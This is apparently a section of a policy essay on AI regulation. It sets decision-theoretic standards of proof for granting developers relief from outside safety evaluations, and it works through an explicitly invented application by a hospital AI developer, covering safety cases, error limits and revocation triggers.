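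## How strong the proof should be, with a worked application

Even after independent checks, a developer's estimate may be wrong. The chance of error a regulator should accept depends on how much relief would save if the estimate is right and the harm it could cause if the estimate is wrong.

### A limit on the chance of being wrong

Let q be the chance that the developer's internal risk model is wrong, so that the AI model's risk is really above the acceptable limit. If the risk model is right, relief saves S, which includes the cost of the duty and of any delay. If it is wrong, relief causes an average net loss of L. Relief does more good than harm on average when

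(1 − q) × S > q × L, which means q < S/(S + L)

Suppose S is $20 million and L is $10 billion. The regulator should grant relief only if the chance that the risk model is wrong is below 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. If L is only $100 million, the limit is 20/120, or about 17%. L is an average, so it can be much smaller than the worst disaster. For example, a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster gives an L of about $10 billion.

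The theory behind this rule comes from law and economics. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) argues that the strength of evidence needed for a decision should depend on its consequences. Doctors choose treatments this way. They might give a cheap, harmless vitamin to a patient who probably doesn't need it, but they want to be almost certain before they start a dangerous cancer treatment. Kaplow suspects that lawyers like the 50% standard in civil cases largely because no other number stands out. Koppl (2018) describes an older version of the idea from a 1968 article by John Kaplan, in which a court convicts only if the expected harm of acquittal is greater than the expected benefit.

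Kaplow treats licences separately from punishments. A punishment matters mostly because people expect it and change their behaviour, while granting or refusing a licence directly allows or prevents future harm. An examiner should therefore require more evidence of safe driving before licensing someone to carry hazardous cargo than before issuing an ordinary licence.

For licences, the share of submitted models that are dangerous also matters. In the earlier example, where 20 of every 100 AI models were dangerous, 9% of those that passed the weaker tests were dangerous. That would meet the 17% limit but not the 0.2% limit. Even with the better tests, the share was 1.2%, six times the stricter limit. To meet that limit, the tests could miss no more than one in 125 dangerous models.

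The same reasoning applies to the burden of proof. If a developer sends no evidence, the regulator knows only that 20% of similar AI models are dangerous, and it should refuse relief under either limit. If that share were only 5%, the 17% limit would allow relief without any evidence about the developer's own model. Placing the burden on the developer therefore makes most sense when mistakes would do serious harm or dangerous models are common.

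#### Can anyone be 99.8% sure?

A limit of 0.2% requires 99.8% confidence that the risk model is right. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) puts the standard for criminal convictions between 90% and 99%, so a developer would need stronger proof than a prosecutor. The 17% limit requires 83% confidence, which is between the usual civil and criminal standards.

It is hard to justify 99.8% confidence in any single argument. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only assuming its main argument is correct. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 10 million, but its argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the developer's figure,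 and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. It cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Many of these mistakes presumably don't change an article's conclusion, but if 10% of articles in elite journals contain them, an error rate of 0.2% in developers' risk models is hard to believe.

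Regulators also have no agreed way to estimate q. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports no known standard guidelines for measuring confidence in safety case arguments and describes credible numbers as very difficult to get. A rough judgement may be enough to tell whether q is above or below 17%, but it can't distinguish 0.2% from 1%. In most cases, regulators would do better to reduce L than to seek near-certainty.

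### Disagreements about S and L

The cost of a mistake, L, is the hardest number to agree on. With S at $20 million, an expert who thinks L is $1 billion would set the limit at 2%, while one who thinks it is $100 billion would set it at 0.02%. If a developer chooses L, it therefore sets its own standard of proof. *Bounding the Black Box* argues that acceptable failure rates need public deliberation and can't be left to companies. For some new uses of AI, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, it finds no accident record or existing consensus to start from.

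An opponent of AI could also claim an L so large that no developer would ever get relief. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that higher stakes justify acting on lower probabilities, and answers the objection that this would prohibit almost anything by saying that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer is reasonable for the most capable AI models, but much weaker for a small one that can't complete most steps of an attack. A regulator should therefore weight each disaster in L by its probability, and ask whoever proposes it to describe how it could plausibly happen.

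Delay can make S much larger than the cost of complying. If it raises S from $20 million to $100 million, the limit for an L of $10 billion rises from 0.2% to 1%. Kaplow adds that companies may not invest at all if they expect a refusal, as with research on new drugs. This effect could be good or bad, since the prospect of refusal also discourages dangerous projects. The effect should be fairly small when the developer can still release its AI model after an outside test.

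The formula also ignores who bears the harm. It treats a dollar the developer saves as offsetting a dollar a hospital loses. A regulator that finds this unfair could count victims' losses three times, which would lower the limit from 17% to 20/320, or about 6%. It could also require the developer to insure the victims, although money can't compensate someone who dies.

### Making mistakes less expensive

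Conditions on relief can reduce L a great deal. In this made-up example, S stays at $20 million:

| Relief | L | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| Limited to one risk and one version of the AI model, on the developer's own servers | $1 billion | 2% |
| Also expires after 6 months instead of 30 | $200 million | 9% |
| Also ends automatically on stated triggers | $100 million | 17% |

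A narrow scope works only if the developer enforces it. Mukundan and colleagues recommend building usage limits into interfaces and staff procedures, because limits that appear only in technical documents may have little effect. If relief covers a model that can't run code, for example, the developer should disable that function instead of just forbidding customers to use it.

Expiry limits how long a mistake can do damage and forces someone to re-examine the evidence. The EU Code's relief can instead remove a scheduled review. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a developer might follow the Code, has the developer fully reassess its most capable AI models at least every six months, except those classed as similarly safe or safer. A developer that wrongly gave its AI model this status would lose one of its best chances to discover the mistake.

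Some changes should end relief before it expires. In their guide to risk reports for AI models that companies use internally, Delaney and colleagues call for a new report when an AI model becomes more capable, has fewer safeguards or is trained in a novel way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. A serious unforeseen incident should also prompt one. The developer has 14 days to update its argument, and reports every three months catch small changes that add up. METR's example includes lighter tests after each further training stage and before the AI model gets new tools.

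If a trigger occurs during relief, the duty should return the same day. Fourteen days is a sensible deadline for a new argument, but the developer shouldn't keep its relief while it writes one. Mukundan and colleagues also want the evidence file to name who can suspend use. Otherwise, an engineer who notices a trigger on a Friday night might have to wait for a committee.

The regulator should never waive the duties to report incidents, keep logs, monitor use and give its staff access, because without them a trigger might go unnoticed. Mukundan and colleagues similarly argue that strong evidence for an AI system's conclusions can't excuse a company from separate legal requirements.

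Expiry can't recall an AI model whose parameters people have already downloaded, and automatic loss of relief can't prevent a disaster in the first week. These conditions can also make relief less valuable. If they reduced S to $10 million, the final limit in the table would fall from 17% to 9%.

### An invented application

This application and all its figures are invented. The hospital developer's AI model has passed the outside test and been on sale for a year. The developer now wants to release a smaller, cheaper AI model without an outside evaluation for cyber attacks. As in the earlier example, S is $3 million, which covers the evaluation and a month's delay.

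If the developer's claim is wrong, the regulator expects relief to lead to $18 million in damage over six months. Of that, $10 million comes from ordinary attacks and $8 million from a 1 in 1,000 chance of an $8 billion nationwide attack. Subtracting the $3 million saving gives an L of $15 million, so the limit is 3/18, or about 17%.

#### How the argument fits together

The developer submits a safety case, a structured argument that the AI model is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a detailed example for a coding agent. The developer supports a large claim by breaking it into smaller ones or substituting another claim for it, and supports the smallest claims with evidence. The example also has "warrants", which state what each step depends on, and "defeaters", which record what could undo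 a claim.

The hospital developer's main claim is that the small AI model will add no more than $5 million a year, the limit set by the regulator, to the damage from ransomware attacks on hospitals. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones about the number of attacks, how much the AI model can help attackers, and the share of attempts its safeguards stop. One warrant is that the tested AI model has the same abilities as the one customers will use.

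In the coding-agent example, the decision is whether to pay for more work, so the safety case doesn't argue that the agent is ready for use. Developers sometimes need to limit their arguments to the decision at hand in the same way. Evidence that the hospital developer has a good testing plan would justify running the tests, but not granting relief.

#### What the developer files

The last column names the work or rule from which each item comes, in some cases adapted from a different purpose:

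| Item | What the developer files | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The $5 million limit, for six months, one version and the developer's own servers | Mukundan and colleagues |
| Risk chain with ranges | Added damage of $1 million a year, or $4.4 million at worst | Murray and colleagues for the chain, Delaney and colleagues for stating the uncertainty |
| Comparison with a reference model | The small AI model solves 48% of 1,000 hacking exercises, and the larger one 62% | Appendix 2 of the EU Code |
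| Tests with safeguards off and on | 1,000 attempts at each of two attack steps with safeguards off, and 500 attempts to get help with them on | METR |
| Past predictions | 70 forecasts of 10% for the larger AI model, of which eight came true | *Probing the Improbable*, on testable predictions |
| Outside replication | An evaluator repeats 100 of the 500 attempts, and 12 succeed | *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, on outside reviewers |
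| Revocation triggers | New tools, further training, weaker safeguards or a serious incident | Delaney and colleagues and METR |

Mukundan and colleagues call their version of such a file a Validity Case. In it, the institution sets out exactly what it claims, what could undermine the claim, why the evidence applies to the intended setting and when reliance on it must change. They warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself, so somebody still has to judge the contents.

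The claim has to state what the developer compares its AI model with. Delaney and colleagues recommend comparing internal AI models with publicly available ones. Here, that would make the claim almost meaningless, because the small AI model adds little to what criminals can already do with the larger one. If each of ten developers used the other nine's products as its baseline, all ten could report almost no added risk while together causing a lot of damage. The hospital developer therefore uses a world without AI as its baseline.

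Its risk chain looks like this:

| Input | Without AI | Best estimate with the small AI model | Worst plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the hospital's network | 20% | 25% | 28% |
| Reach the backups | 10% | 16% | 18% |
| Lock the files in time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole chain | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Attempts per year | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts to get help that safeguards stop | – | 90% | 87% |
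| Added damage per year | – | $1 million | $4.4 million |

The government supplies the figures for the number of attempts, and the other ranges come from the tests. For example, 50 of the 500 attempts to get help in those tests succeeded. The 95% range for the success rate extends to about 13%, so the safeguards might stop only 87% of attempts. Even if every input has its worst value, the added damage is below $5 million.

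The rest of the file is encouraging. The 14-percentage-point gap between the two AI models' scores is much larger than the sampling error of about four points. Eight of the 70 forecast events happened, when seven were expected. The outside evaluator, chosen by the regulator for the reasons in the last section, got a result close to the developer's. Repeating 100 attempts is much cheaper than a full evaluation, which would also look for routes to harm that the developer hadn't considered.

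The developer also files the prompts, tools and scoring rules for its tests; the strongest arguments against its conclusion; and an explanation of any missing evidence, as Delaney and colleagues recommend. An appendix describes how the developer would respond to an emergency.

#### Why the regulator refuses

The appendix on tools shows that the AI model in the tests could only write text, but the version customers will use can also run code. The developer added this function after the tests, and neither the comparison with the larger AI model nor the outside replication covered it. The warrant that the two versions have the same abilities is therefore false.

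Running code could matter a lot. If the other inputs have their best values, the chance that an attacker with help completes the whole chain would have to rise from 2% to 6% to push the added damage over $5 million. At their worst values, it would have to reach only 2.9%. The regulator thinks there is a 25% chance that the new function puts the AI model over the limit, and a 4% chance that something else in the application is wrong enough to do so. If these are independent, the chance of at least one such problem is

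1 − 0.75 × 0.96 = 28%

The regulator refuses relief because the 25% is above the 17% limit, which would be enough on its own. The good forecasting record doesn't make up for the missing test. Mukundan and colleagues warn against averaging evidence into a single score that hides a serious weakness.

They also distinguish missing evidence from evidence that contradicts a claim. The hospital developer is missing evidence, so it can obtain more or narrow the use. If a test had shown that the AI model with the new function exceeded the limit, everyone would have to stop relying on the claim until the developer had investigated the problem.

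#### What would cure it

The developer could repeat the tests with the code function on and have the outside evaluator repeat a sample. Suppose these tests catch nine out of ten AI models that the function puts over the limit and never fail a safe one. If the AI model passes, the chance of a problem with the function falls from 25% to 2.5/77.5, or about 3%. Adding the 4% chance of another problem brings the total to about 7%, so the regulator can grant relief.

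Alternatively, the developer could release the AI model without the code function. The chance that its claim is wrong would then be 4%, and the developer wouldn't need to run new tests. It would have to apply again before adding the function.

Neither cure would be enough if the developer planned to publish the AI model's parameters. If publication raised L to $1.5 billion, the limit would be 0.2%, and a 4% chance of error would be 20 times that limit.

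In either case, relief lasts six months. Each month, the evaluator makes 100 new attempts to get forbidden help, and relief ends if 18 or more succeed. If the safeguards still stop 90% of attempts, the developer has about a 1% chance of losing its relief by bad luck each month, or 6% over six months. If the safeguards weaken and stop only 80%, the evaluator has a 73% chance of detecting this within one month and a 93% chance within two.

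### How each position would decide

| Position | First application (28% chance of error) | After tests with the code function (7%) | Without the code function (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove safety first, with 95% confidence | Refuse | Refuse | Grant |
| Regulators accept the assessment unless they can show danger | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Developers earn relief with tested risk models, with a 17% limit | Refuse | Grant | Grant |

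Supporters of proof first might be stricter than the table suggests. If the developer's claim is wrong, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nationwide attack within six months. Even without the code function, the risk from this route is therefore 4% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 25,000. A regulator that set a limit of 1 in 100,000 for such attacks would refuse all three applications.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) takes a similarly strict approach to a hypothetical project to build much more advanced AI. It recommends requiring affirmative safety cases at set stages, but acknowledges that nobody can yet build full ones for AI models significantly more advanced than today's. The hospital developer has an easier task because its AI model is less capable than one already on sale. But at a 7% chance of error, refusing relief after the new tests would still mean giving up an average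 net benefit of about $1.7 million.

Under the second position, the developer gets relief the first time it applies. An untested function isn't evidence of a specific danger, so officials have no grounds to object. If the developer has to publish its file, an outside researcher might notice the mismatch, but customers would already be using the AI model. At a 28% chance of error, relief has an average net cost of about $2 million.

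A regulator that follows the third position avoids that loss and still grants relief once the developer has tested the code function. But its decision depends heavily on the 25% estimate. If the regulator had put the chance of a problem with the function at 10%, the total chance of error would have been about 14%, and it would have granted the first application without the missing test. To prevent this, the regulator could require tests of the exact version that customers will use, whatever its estimate of the risk.
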